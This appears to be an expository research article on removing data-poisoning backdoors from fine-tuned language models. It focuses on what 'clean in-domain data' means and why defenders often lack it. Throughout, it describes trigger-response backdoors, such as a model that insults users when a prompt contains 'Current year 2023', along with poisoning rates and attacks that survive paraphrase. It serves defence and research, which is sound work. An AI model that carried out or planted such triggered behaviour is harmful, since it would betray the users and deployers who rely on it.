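# Removing backdoors from fine-tuned language models without clean data from the same domain

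## Backdoors in fine-tuned models and what removal requires

A backdoor in a language model is a learned link between a trigger (a word, phrase, style or sentence pattern in the input) and a behaviour that an attacker chose. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary use rarely exposes the backdoor. Fine-tuning is a convenient time to plant one because the people who fine-tune models often collect their examples from outside sources.

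A language model is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more particular set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers inside the network, to make the desired responses more probable. Formally, it minimises

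$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The sum is over the fine-tuning mixture, which is all the datasets the trainer combined, in whatever proportions. The base model is the model before fine-tuning.

Full-weight fine-tuning lets every weight in a model change, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), and the model computes with $W + BA$. The rank $r$ is small. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* mentions a service whose default is 32. At that rank, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. The adapter file is some tens of megabytes, and a user can swap adapters without reloading the base model.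 An adapter can contain a backdoor just as a full set of weights can.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model learns the behaviour they want. The running example here is a deliberately crude backdoor that Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used in *Simulate and Eliminate*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, on public collections of instructions and answers (Stanford Alpaca, or 200,000 examples from OpenOrca), and poisoned 5% of the training examples. In each poisoned example, the prompt contains the trigger phrase "Current year 2023" and the answer begins with "You are stupid". In one of their samples, the backdoored model is asked for the data type of a sentence about climbers on Mount Everest. It correctly answers that the sentence is a string, but when the trigger precedes the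 prompt, it opens with the insult before giving the same answer.

The fine-tuning mixture is $\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ contains the clean pairs and $\mathcal{P}$ the poisoned pairs. Let $\tau(x)$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied, and let $r_t$ be the triggered response, here "You are stupid". The loss above treats both sets alike. To make the answers in both sets probable, the model has to produce $r_t$ when the trigger is present and leave it out otherwise, and this behavior is the backdoor. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough for the trigger to work nearly every time.

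Writing the trigger as a function $\tau$ rather than a string allows for triggers that can't be found by searching for a phrase. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested triggers that included an inserted random string, prompts reworded in Shakespearean style, and prompts recast into a fixed grammatical pattern. The triggered response also varies. The insult stands in for more serious responses, such as insecure code or compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

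Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its attack success rate (ASR) and its utility. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. It was 99.98% for Llama 2 fine-tuned on the poisoned Alpaca data. Utility is how well the model performs ordinary tasks without the trigger, which Li and colleagues measured with multiple-choice exams of general knowledge and school science. ASR is easy to compute when the triggered response is a fixed phrase, but harder to measure when the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues counted every triggered harmful prompt that the model did not refuse, using keyword matching on 99 prompts. A model with weak safety training would score high on that measure even without a backdoor, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the same model's rate on the same prompts without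 the trigger.

### Removal as two conditions

It is tempting to define removal as getting the ASR down to zero. But a model that answers everything with gibberish has an ASR of zero, and so does one that refuses whenever it sees "Current year 2023". Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give a better definition. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the suspect model, the fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor, and $\theta'$ the weights after cleaning. Then for ordinary prompts $x$ the defender wants

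$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The condition on the left requires the cleaned model to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and the one on the right requires it to answer ordinary prompts as it did before cleaning. In the running example, the cleaned model should say that the Everest sentence is a string, whether or not the year comes first, with roughly the probabilities that the suspect model gave without the year.

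Both conditions take the suspect model's own behaviour on untriggered prompts as the standard, so a defender who has never seen a clean version of the model can still define success. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), on models that generate text by filling in masked positions, uses the two conditions directly as a training objective. A frozen copy of the suspect model is given each prompt without the trigger, and the copy under repair is trained to match those predictions whether or not its own prompt contains the trigger, so no one has to supply correct answers.

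The standard has some odd consequences, though. It preserves the suspect model's mistakes, so a repair that improved the model's answers to ordinary prompts would break the condition on the right, even if it raised the model's exam score. "Current year 2023" also carries real information, which a good model ought to use if the prompt goes on to ask the age of someone born in 1990. The approximation signs therefore have to be read loosely enough to allow such differences.

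The larger difficulty is that the definition depends on the trigger $\tau$, which most defenders don't know. Kim and colleagues assume that someone has already identified it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, address the harder task of breaking the link for an unknown trigger inserted anywhere in the prompt, while preserving utility on benign prompts.

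Removal changes the suspect model's weights, whereas two related defences leave them as they were. The first is a filter that inspects each incoming prompt and holds back those that seem to carry a trigger. Some filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, which works on random strings but presumably much less well on a fluent phrase like "Current year 2023". If the filter misses a prompt, the backdoor still fires. The second defence is to filter the training data, where the trainer tries to find the poisoned examples and drop them before or during training. This can prevent a backdoor, but it doesn't help with an already trained model unless the trainer repeats the training.

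Repeating the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples may not be much of a burden. Li and colleagues justify backdoor removal partly by the computation retraining requires, which is a fair argument for models poisoned during their original training on huge bodies of text but a weak one for the fine-tuned models in their experiments. The poisoned fine-tuning of Llama2-7b took about an hour on two graphics processors with Alpaca, and about five hours with OpenOrca. At that scale, the obstacle is knowing which examples to drop, or having the examples at all.

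### Three defenders

A defender's options depend on what they have access to and what they can change. The trainer, who assembled the fine-tuning mixture and ran the training, has the most options. They have the base model, the training algorithm and every example, but don't know which examples are poisoned. They can change any part of the training, including by dropping a dataset, adding examples, altering the procedure or starting over. Iwahana and colleagues consider this as one of their two settings, in which an attacker has slipped poisoned examples into data that the trainer collected from third parties.

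In their other setting, a recipient downloads a finished model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and runs it locally. The recipient typically has the weights but none of the data. With the weights, the recipient can read the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input), delete or edit parts of the network, and train it further. Kim and colleagues assume exactly this level of access, and explicitly state that their defender has neither the base model nor the fine-tuning mixture.

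In the adapter-only case that Li and Kim consider, the defender receives the suspect model as a LoRA adapter and can run the frozen base model but cannot inspect or update its weights. Any backdoor removal therefore has to happen in the adapter. Discarding the adapter would remove any backdoor stored in it, but would also undo the fine-tuning.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has the examples used in fine-tuning, as a trainer does, but has less access to the model than someone who downloads its weights. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the customer uploads example conversations, picks a model, and can set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. The customer can then monitor the loss and token accuracy on the training and validation data, and deploy any of the three most recent checkpoints (versions saved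 at the end of each pass). OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar process, after which the customer receives a model ID to send prompts to. The customer cannot use this ID to read activations or prune neurons. The repair available is further fine-tuning on different examples, which both companies allow on a model the customer has already fine-tuned.

Thinking Machines, by contrast, lets customers of its Tinker service, which trains LoRA adapters on open models, download the resulting weights. These customers can use the same tools as someone who receives a model's weights, and they also have their own data. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It no longer accepts new users, and according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers have until January 6, 2027 to start training jobs. Customers can keep using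 the models they have already fine-tuned, including any that contain backdoors, until OpenAI retires the base models.

### What clean data are for

Clean data are examples that do not pair the trigger with the attacker's response. Nearly every removal method uses some clean data, which serve three different purposes.

To change a model by training, a defender needs examples of what it should do instead. Clean examples normally lack the trigger, so they only indirectly train the model's response to triggered prompts. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explained the problem for image and speech classifiers. Some neurons in the backdoored networks were inactive on clean inputs and became active only when the trigger appeared. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so clean fine-tuning leaves those neurons unchanged. The paper's results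 only partly fit this explanation, because clean fine-tuning sometimes worked. It cut the attack success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, but only lowered that of a speech backdoor from 77% to 44% and that of a traffic-sign backdoor from 99% to 92%.

Clean examples also protect utility. Any change large enough to break the backdoor may damage the model's other abilities, and training on ordinary prompts with good answers helps preserve them. A small or narrow sample does this poorly because the model can overfit to it and lose abilities the sample doesn't cover.

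Clean data also lets a defender test the model. Checking whether it still answers ordinary prompts as before requires a supply of such prompts, and OpenAI advises customers to set some aside before training, with about the same variety as the training examples. A defender who knows the trigger can also insert it into these held-out prompts to measure the attack success rate (ASR). Without the trigger, a defender can check only whether the model still answers ordinary prompts as before, however much clean data they have.

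Each of these uses requires data with different properties. Prompts without answers can't be used for plain SFT, but they are enough for comparing the model before and after removal. For testing, the prompts most need to resemble the ones users will send. A dataset could therefore be adequate for breaking the backdoor but of little use for measuring how much the removal damaged the model.

In the early work on image classifiers, defenders used one small clean sample for every step of removal. Liu and colleagues assumed a customer who sent a dataset to an outside company for training and kept back a validation set, drawn from the same distribution, that the attacker never saw. She ran those clean inputs through the returned network and deleted the least active neurons one after another. She had no trigger to test with, so she stopped when accuracy on the validation set fell too far, then fine-tuned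 the remaining network on clean data. For the speech backdoor, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) gave their defender 5% of the clean training data. The defender used it first to fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network and then to train the original to match that copy's internal attention maps, which removed most of the effect of six attacks.

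A customer who had supplied the training data already had a clean sample from the same distribution, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model does not. The removal task in *Simulate and Eliminate* still starts with a small clean dataset, which the defender may take from the original training data or from other sources.

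## What counts as clean and what counts as in-domain

"Clean in-domain data" can refer to four separate properties, which papers on backdoor removal often treat as one: the examples contain no poison, they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, they include correct responses, and the suspect model has already trained on them. The customer's validation set in *Fine-Pruning* had the first three properties, but the network had never trained on it.

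### Four properties that come apart

An example can contain the trigger and still be clean, because the poison is the pairing of the trigger with the attacker's response. Li, Chen and colleagues, whose insult backdoor is the running example, propose that a defender who knows the trigger, "Current year 2023", insert it into ordinary prompts and keep the ordinary answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to ignore the phrase. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used similar repair data. It planted up to eight backdoors by training models further on web text from the FineWeb-Edu collection, then used different samples from the same collection to train the models to ignore the triggers.

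Clean examples need not be correct, either, so a dataset full of honest mistakes would still be clean for the purpose of backdoor removal. Li, Chen and colleagues took their Alpaca data from a copy named "alpaca-cleaned", where "cleaned" refers to faulty examples in the original release, not to backdoors. They then poisoned 5% of the training portion. A dataset with no mistakes might also be poisoned. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attacks on image classifiers that alter only the labels, only the images, or both. When an attacker alters only the images, every label is right. A text version might consist of favourable film reviews that all contain the trigger and are all labelled "favourable". A classifier trained on these correctly labelled reviews could still learn that the trigger means "favourable".

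This complicates plans to get clean data by having people check it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes 250 guaranteed clean examples, on the grounds that trusted people could write or filter that many by hand. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, people were good at spotting poisoned examples with wrong labels, though they missed some. When the labels were right, they did about as well as random selection. Those attacks made small changes to images, which have no exact equivalent in text, but a reviewer could easily overlook an ordinary sentence pattern followed by a plausible answer.

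A few poisoned examples missed in a supposedly clean dataset can be enough to spoil a repair. With 1,000 clean images, a removal method called I-BAU cut the attack success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor from 97.4% to 12.58%. When Zeng and colleagues included eight poisoned images in the thousand, the rate after repair was 81.82%. With Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, the rate after repair rose from 18.83% to 62.67% when 30 of the images were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues say the five defences they tested failed at under 1% contamination, and *SAGE* (2026) repeats that figure, but the Neural Cleanse result was for 3%. These numbers come from image models and may not carry over to language models.

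Some methods need no correct responses at all. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, repaired image classifiers by training a partly reset copy to match the suspect network's outputs on unlabelled images. The method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* also uses a small pool of prompts without answers. Whether such data are clean depends only on the prompts. If a prompt contains the trigger and the suspect model supplies the answer, the defender has created a poisoned example. Similarly, if a company ran a backdoored model on its support desk and saved the conversations for later use, the logs would be in-domain but would include every insult the trigger had produced.

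The remaining property, whether the model has already trained on the data, matters because familiar examples may change a suspect model very little. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores is the predicted probability distribution minus the target, which puts all the probability on the correct token. If the model already gives that token a probability near 1, this gradient is near zero and the weights hardly move. Li, Chen and colleagues drew their in-domain repair data from the first 10,000 examples of the fine-tuning dataset, 90% of which had been used for training. If the split was random, the suspect model had already trained on about 9,000 of them, including about 450 in poisoned form. Their out-of-domain examples came from another collection and were new to the fine-tuned model, so their comparison of in-domain and out-of-domain data also compares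 familiar data with new data.

Text outside the fine-tuning mixture may still have appeared in the base model's pretraining data, which includes a great deal of web text. Some of that web text may be poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a test comment on a WordPress site that survived both web crawling and plain-text extraction.

The table below shows which of the four properties hold for data from these experiments and for three hypothetical cases. Exactly one property holds in each of the last four rows.

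| Data | Free of poison | Same source as a fine-tuning dataset | Correct responses supplied | Already seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, in-domain repair data | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, out-of-domain repair data | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pang and colleagues, unlabelled images from the original test set | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pang and colleagues, unlabelled images from another collection | yes | no | no | no |
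| New support logs with replies by the backdoored model (hypothetical) | no | yes | no | no |
| Correctly labelled but poisoned reviews from an unrelated site (hypothetical) | no | no | yes | no |
| A web page with a planted comment, read in original training (hypothetical) | no | no | no | yes |

### In-domain relative to what?

Li, Chen and colleagues call repair data in-domain when they come from the same source as the poisoned data, and out-of-domain when they share no examples with the full fine-tuning dataset. The terms are not exact opposites because their definitions compare the repair data with different datasets and use different tests, shared source and shared examples.

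As a result, some data fit both definitions and some fit neither. An unused portion of the poisoned dataset has the same source as the poison but shares no examples with the fine-tuning set, so it is both in-domain and out-of-domain. If a trainer mixes a poisoned dataset with an untouched one, examples from the untouched dataset are in the fine-tuning set but don't share the poison's source, so they are neither. The experiments avoided such mixtures because each model had only one fine-tuning dataset, either Alpaca or OpenOrca. A more workable rule for a mixture counts data as in-domain if they come from the same source as any dataset in it, and as out-of-domain if they share neither source nor examples with it.

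Other papers draw the boundary differently. In *MBTSAD* (2025), the defender has a small clean dataset for the suspect model's task, so "domain" is defined by task. This definition works tolerably for a classifier that only sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it is of little use for a general assistant, whose task is to answer any prompt. Pang and colleagues used images from outside the classifier's learned categories as out-of-distribution data. In *PromptFix* (2024), Zhang, Xi and colleagues tested their repair of text classifiers under "domain shift", with models trained on unknown data sources in mind. A result on "out-of-domain data" in one of these papers may therefore involve data that counts as in-domain in another.

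### Mixtures and coverage

Li, Chen and colleagues add that whether a defender has access to in-domain or out-of-domain data depends on which datasets the trainer mixed to fine-tune the model. They don't develop the point, but it matters for any model fine-tuned on more than one dataset.

Suppose the mixture contains datasets $D_1, \dots, D_k$, and let $w_i$ be the share of the training examples that came from $D_i$, so that the weights add up to 1. Let $H$ be the set of datasets for which the defender holds clean samples. The defender's coverage of the mixture is

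$$c = \sum_{i \in H} w_i.$$

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples. A public instruction set supplies 60%, the company's private support logs supply 30%, and code data that nobody can now identify supply 10%. A defender who downloads the finished model can get the public set but not the logs or the code, so coverage is 60%.

That figure describes how much of the model's fine-tuning the defender can sample, and it doesn't reveal whether the samples have anything to do with the backdoor. Let $q_i$ be the share of the poisoned examples that entered through $D_i$. The defender's coverage of the poison is

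$$b = \sum_{i \in H} q_i.$$

The defender holds the same data in each of the following three cases, but $b$ differs. If all the poison is in the private support logs, $b$ is zero even though $c$ is 60%, so the public data are in-domain for the model but out-of-domain for the backdoor. If all the poison is in the public set, $b$ is 100%. If the attacker split it evenly between the public set and the code, $b$ is 50%.

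A defender's clean data can cover most of the mixture and still miss all the poison. If the poisoning rate over the whole mixture is $\rho$, the rate within dataset $i$ is $\rho q_i / w_i$. At an overall rate of 0.5%, the invented company's mixture has 500 poisoned examples. If they were all in one dataset, they would make up 0.8% of the public set, 1.7% of the support logs or 5% of the code. A dataset can contain all the poison as long as its weight is at least $\rho$. A rate of 0.5% was enough in the running example, so in principle a defender could cover 99.5% of a mixture and none of the poison. An attack that extreme may fail, because a model trained on a small source in which every example is poisoned might learn to react to the source's style instead of the trigger. But a source with 1% or 2% of the weight could also hold many ordinary examples.

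If the attacker had scattered the poison at random over the whole mixture, $b$ would be about equal to $c$. But attackers presumably poison whatever they can write to. Obvious targets include a support channel that accepts messages from anyone and a public dataset that anyone can alter and upload again under a similar name. It's hard to say whether this makes $b$ higher or lower than $c$ in practice.

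The relevant quantity for measuring damage to the model's ordinary work is $c$. With 60% coverage, the invented company's defender can check that the model still follows general instructions but has no examples for checking its support replies. For breaking the backdoor, $b$ seems more relevant, since the public data contain no prompts like those used to train the model to respond to the trigger. Repair might still work when $b$ is zero, because the backdoor may not be confined to the domain where it was taught. The model may have learned to insult the user whenever it sees "Current year 2023", whatever the rest of the prompt is about.

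Coverage is also a crude measure, because it counts a dataset as covered whether the defender has ten examples or ten thousand. Weights by number of examples can differ a good deal from weights by number of tokens, since a code file may be much longer than a support reply. Defenders may not know the weights. Kim and colleagues assume a defender with no access to the mixture, who couldn't calculate even $c$. The unidentified 10% may also be code that the defender already has, so the coverage given as 60% could be anywhere between 60% and 70%.

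### Hard cases

The sum also assumes that the datasets are distinct, but often they aren't. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 83 popular datasets for fine-tuning and similar training, which produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links. Of the 83, 17 had more than 1% internal duplication, and one, open-instruct-v1, had 46.48% because it included another dataset both directly and inside a larger collection. A defender with samples of one dataset may therefore hold part of several others.

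**An unused split of the same dataset** comes from the right source, and the model hasn't trained on it. Whether it is clean depends on when the attacker poisoned the data. Li, Chen and colleagues held out 10% of each dataset for testing and poisoned only the training portion, so their held-out examples stayed clean until they added triggers for the test. If an attacker poisons the dataset before the trainer downloads and splits it, both portions contain poison at about the same rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a thousand held-out examples would include about five poisoned ones, not far below the eight that defeated I-BAU.

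**A clean public copy of the poisoned dataset** is about the best data a defender can hope for. Suppose a trainer used an altered copy of Alpaca from a third party, and the defender has the original. The defender's data then come from the same source as both the training mixture and the poison. The model has already seen most of these examples, and the defender has the correct versions of the ones the attacker changed. The in-domain experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues closely resembles this case. But the defender has to be right about which copy the attacker altered. If they can get both copies, they can find the poison directly by comparing them line by line.

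**Two datasets with a common source** are harder to classify. OpenOrca takes its prompts from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and pairs them with new answers written by GPT models. Li, Shang and colleagues found that FLAN was the most reused of the general-purpose datasets they traced, with seven datasets derived directly from it. They also observe that prompts often stay unchanged through several rounds of reuse, while the answers depend on the model that wrote them. For a model fine-tuned on FLAN, then, OpenOrca's prompts are in-domain but its answers are arguably out-of-domain.

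If any shared ancestor counts as a shared source, very little is out-of-domain. Even Alpaca and OpenOrca, which Li, Chen and colleagues treat as out-of-domain for each other, both contain answers written by GPT models. But shared ancestry still matters, because contamination spreads through it. Caco-1.3M, a training set for mathematical reasoning, contains 37.95% of the problems in the Omni-MATH test. They came in through other datasets, and Caco's makers never deliberately included them. Poisoned pairs could presumably spread in the same way, so a defender might repair a model with an apparently unrelated dataset that contains the poison they want to remove.

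A dataset derived from a poisoned one can also help remove the backdoor. If the later dataset copies the poisoned prompts but replaces their answers, it pairs the trigger with good answers instead of insults, which is what overwrite fine-tuning does on purpose.

**Data in the same chat format but on other topics** is out-of-domain by source. Two datasets may both open with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by one question and one answer, while one is about cooking and the other about tax. In a surface comparison of the text, they would look more related than they are. But format could matter more to a backdoor than topic. Zhang and colleagues note that some backdoors in the TrojAI competition, a public test of backdoor detection, fire only when the trigger is in a particular half of the input. For such a backdoor, repair data with a similar layout might be more useful than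 data on a similar subject.

**Responses rewritten by another model** are not automatically clean. The prompts still come from the same source, and the new answers may be better or worse than the originals. Rewriting "You are stupid. The data type of the given information is a string" would probably remove the insult, but subtler responses may survive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, paragraph-by-paragraph rephrasing left a jailbreak trigger intact in only 6.7% of documents, while planted claims that one thing was better than another survived in 65.3%. That test rephrased whole documents, whereas a defender who rewrites only the answers leaves the trigger in place and has to rely on the new answers being good. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that worked even after another model had paraphrased every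 sample. The attack could also plant behaviour triggered by a password.

### Measuring the distance between domains

No available numerical measure of distance settles these cases. To measure duplication, Li, Shang and colleagues counted exact matches of instruction, input and answer, a test that would find no overlap between two datasets with identical prompts and different answers. Comparing short runs of words or numerical representations of meaning can catch looser matches, but it can still miss a link once someone has rewritten or expanded the text. Tracing a dataset's documented ancestry can recover such links, although Li, Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover sources that dataset creators omit or conceal. The diversity scores they report describe how varied a single dataset is, not how close it is to another. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform for comparing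 training datasets, scores properties such as difficulty, clarity and correctness. It usefully rates prompts separately from prompt–answer pairs, but these scores don't measure the distance between datasets either.

A defender would want a measure that predicts how much training on a given dataset will lower the attack success rate, but nobody appears to have tested any of these measures for that. Even a good measure of textual similarity could only compare the repair data with the parts of the mixture the defender can identify. In the invented company's case, it could confirm that the public data resemble 60% of the mixture, but not show how close they are to poison hidden in logs the defender has never seen.

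## Why a defender may have no clean in-domain data

### Undisclosed mixtures

The defender at the invented company knew that a public instruction set made up 60% of the fine-tuning mixture. Most people who download a fine-tuned model know less. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with its training datasets and base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models, 7.1% had a dataset tag and 29.6% had a base model tag.

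The 7.1% figure probably understates what a defender could learn about a model worth downloading. Only 7.7% of the models had any likes, so the count includes many that hardly anyone uses. Some uploaders also name their data in the text of the model card (the model's documentation page) without adding the tag. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis in which 14% of 159,000 models had disclosed training datasets.

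For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to record the data sources of 2,875 popular models. By their measure, models with disclosed and available training data received 39% of downloads in 2025, down from 79.3% in 2022. For a model derived from another, they counted only the data used to derive it, which is the data a defender needs. Part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. Most earlier downloads were of small models for classifying or indexing text and images, whose makers usually disclosed their data.

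A model card may not describe the training data, and some models have no card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a card in January 2026, but the quality was very uneven. Across Hugging Face as a whole, over 31% of the available models had no card in March 2025, according to *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025). *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 cards. Of the training sections that uploaders had filled in, 32.7% discussed the training data, and that discussion might cover only the size of the dataset or a processing step such as converting the text to lower case.

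The companies that make the base models disclose little too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the least disclosed topics. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the indicators and the list of companies changed, but most companies that appeared in both years scored lower in 2025. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 30. Meta and Alibaba made the Llama and Qwen models in the running example.

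The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must name large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most text, and describe licensed, private, user and synthetic data in general terms. They don't have to disclose individual examples or the proportions of the mixture. A defender could learn from the summary that a provider used FLAN, but not how much of it, and a small poisoned dataset might not be named.

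This duty doesn't apply to most fine-tuned models anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines of the same month, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The five-hour fine-tuning run on OpenOrca in the running example used far less than that.

### Private, licensed and deleted data

A defender who knows a dataset's name may still be unable to get its contents. A company's support logs contain customers' names and complaints, so sharing the logs could break the law or the company's own promises. The company may have deleted them for the same reason. Data vendors often sell text on terms that forbid the buyer from sharing it. In their questions to companies, Wan and colleagues distinguish public data from licensed data, data from users, newly commissioned human work and synthetic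 data. An outsider can normally get only the public data.

Public data can also disappear. EleutherAI's public pretraining dataset, the Pile, included a large collection of books called Books3. The site that hosted Books3 took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. After that, a defender without a copy would have had to find one and decide whether they could lawfully use it.

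Defenders often find it hard to tell which datasets they can legally use. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a finding that only 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form. A cautious company might decide not to train on a dataset without a clear licence, even to repair a model that someone else had already trained on it. Poor documentation also makes it harder to identify the right version of a dataset. The same review cites a study of 7,433 dataset cards in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

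### Releases without data

Many developers publish only a model's weights. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more models released without training data than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress or repackage other people's models. A model that has passed through several intermediaries may have been fine-tuned on several data mixtures, each known to a different person.

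Li and Kim repair models with and without access to the full weights, and they regard full access as the less common case. A defender who receives only an adapter has none of the data used to train it, but must have some way to run the base model, because the adapter can't work alone. A defender who downloads a complete set of weights with no record of where they came from has no such access to the base model.

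### Data that may contain the poison

A trainer who suspects that their own data has been poisoned has every training example but doesn't know which ones are clean.

Taking a small random sample doesn't reliably solve this. If a share $\rho$ of a large dataset is poisoned, the probability that $n$ random examples include no poison is about

$$(1-\rho)^n.$$

At the running example's poisoning rate of 5%, a sample of 64 has about a 4% chance of being clean, and a sample of 200 has almost none. At 0.5%, the chance is 73% for 64 examples, 37% for 200 and under 1% for 1,000. The trainer also can't tell whether a given sample is clean. It may not have to be, but a handful of poisoned examples can spoil a repair, as Zeng and colleagues found with I-BAU.

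Zeng and colleagues tested human reviewers and existing automated tools for picking out clean examples, and many of the tools chose worse subsets than random selection would have. Their own method uses the fact that a model trained only on clean examples tends to predict poisoned ones badly. It gives each example a weight and searches for weights under which training on the heavily weighted examples produces a high loss on the rest. In their image experiments, it selected subsets with no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks.

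This idea should work well on text for a backdoor like the insult. A model that has learned only from polite answers gives "You are stupid" a very low probability, so those examples would stand out. The favourable film reviews that all contain a trigger would be harder to find, because a model trained on clean reviews would correctly label them favourable and show no unusual loss. Li, Chen and colleagues allow their defender to filter a clean dataset out of the poisoned training corpus, but they don't explain how. In their experiments, they knew which examples they had poisoned.

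The amount of poison an attacker needs also affects how hard the search is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionately more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern was similar in their fine-tuning experiments. If this holds generally, a poisoning rate measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate an attacker would need on a larger one. The 0.5% that sufficed in the running example would be about 230 examples in the training portion of Alpaca, which has roughly 52,000 examples in all.

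If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, a larger dataset is harder to clean, but a small random sample from it is more likely to be clean. Suppose a million fine-tuning examples include 250 poisoned ones. Finding all 250 would be very difficult, and retraining on the whole dataset would plant the backdoor again. Yet a random sample of 200 would contain no poisoned examples about 95% of the time. A trainer might therefore be able to collect enough clean data for a small repair without being able to clean the full dataset.

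### Why not simply fine-tune again?

Suppose a defender has a clean base model and enough clean in-domain data to produce a model as good as the suspect one. They could discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base model again, without knowing anything about the trigger. The new model would never have been trained on the poisoned data, so its attack success rate would be that of an ordinary model. A repaired model could at best match it. If this is right, backdoor removal matters mainly to defenders who lack either the clean base model or enough clean data.

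Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report results in *Lethe* that support this argument, although they don't present them as a test of it. They repaired versions of Llama 2 that had been backdoored by various attacks, using the task of labelling the emotion in a tweet. After repair, accuracy on clean tweets ranged from 82.4% to 93.0% and the attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.2%, depending on the attack. To check that their method didn't harm models without backdoors, they also fine-tuned Llama 2 on clean data alone, which gave 92.4% accuracy with LoRA and 91.6% with full-weight training. So a customer who could retrain would get about the same accuracy as the best repairs, and about ten percentage points more than the worst.

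The low scores after repair come from attacks that edit the model's weights directly. Those models had accuracies of only 71% to 76% before repair, and repair improved them considerably. But that improvement doesn't matter to a customer who wants a working classifier and can train a better one from scratch.

It is less clear how often defenders lack a clean base model. Li and Kim describe clean reference models as rarely available in practice. In *Fine-mixing*, by contrast, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assume that a defender can always download the original BERT, an early language model, from its official source. Their assumption seems better for well-known base models. A Hugging Face model's tags are also about four times as likely to name a base model as to name a dataset, and an adapter is useless without its base model. Defenders therefore more often lack clean data than a clean base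 model.

A base model from an official source isn't necessarily clean. Li, Chen and colleagues motivate their work partly by the risk that attackers poison the web text used in pretraining. Fine-tuning a base model poisoned this way would start from the same backdoor. In their experiments, however, they plant the backdoor while fine-tuning public base models, then give the defender 10,000 clean examples. They don't report the natural comparison, which is to fine-tune the original base model on those examples. They assume that the defender has only the suspect model, which rules out that option.

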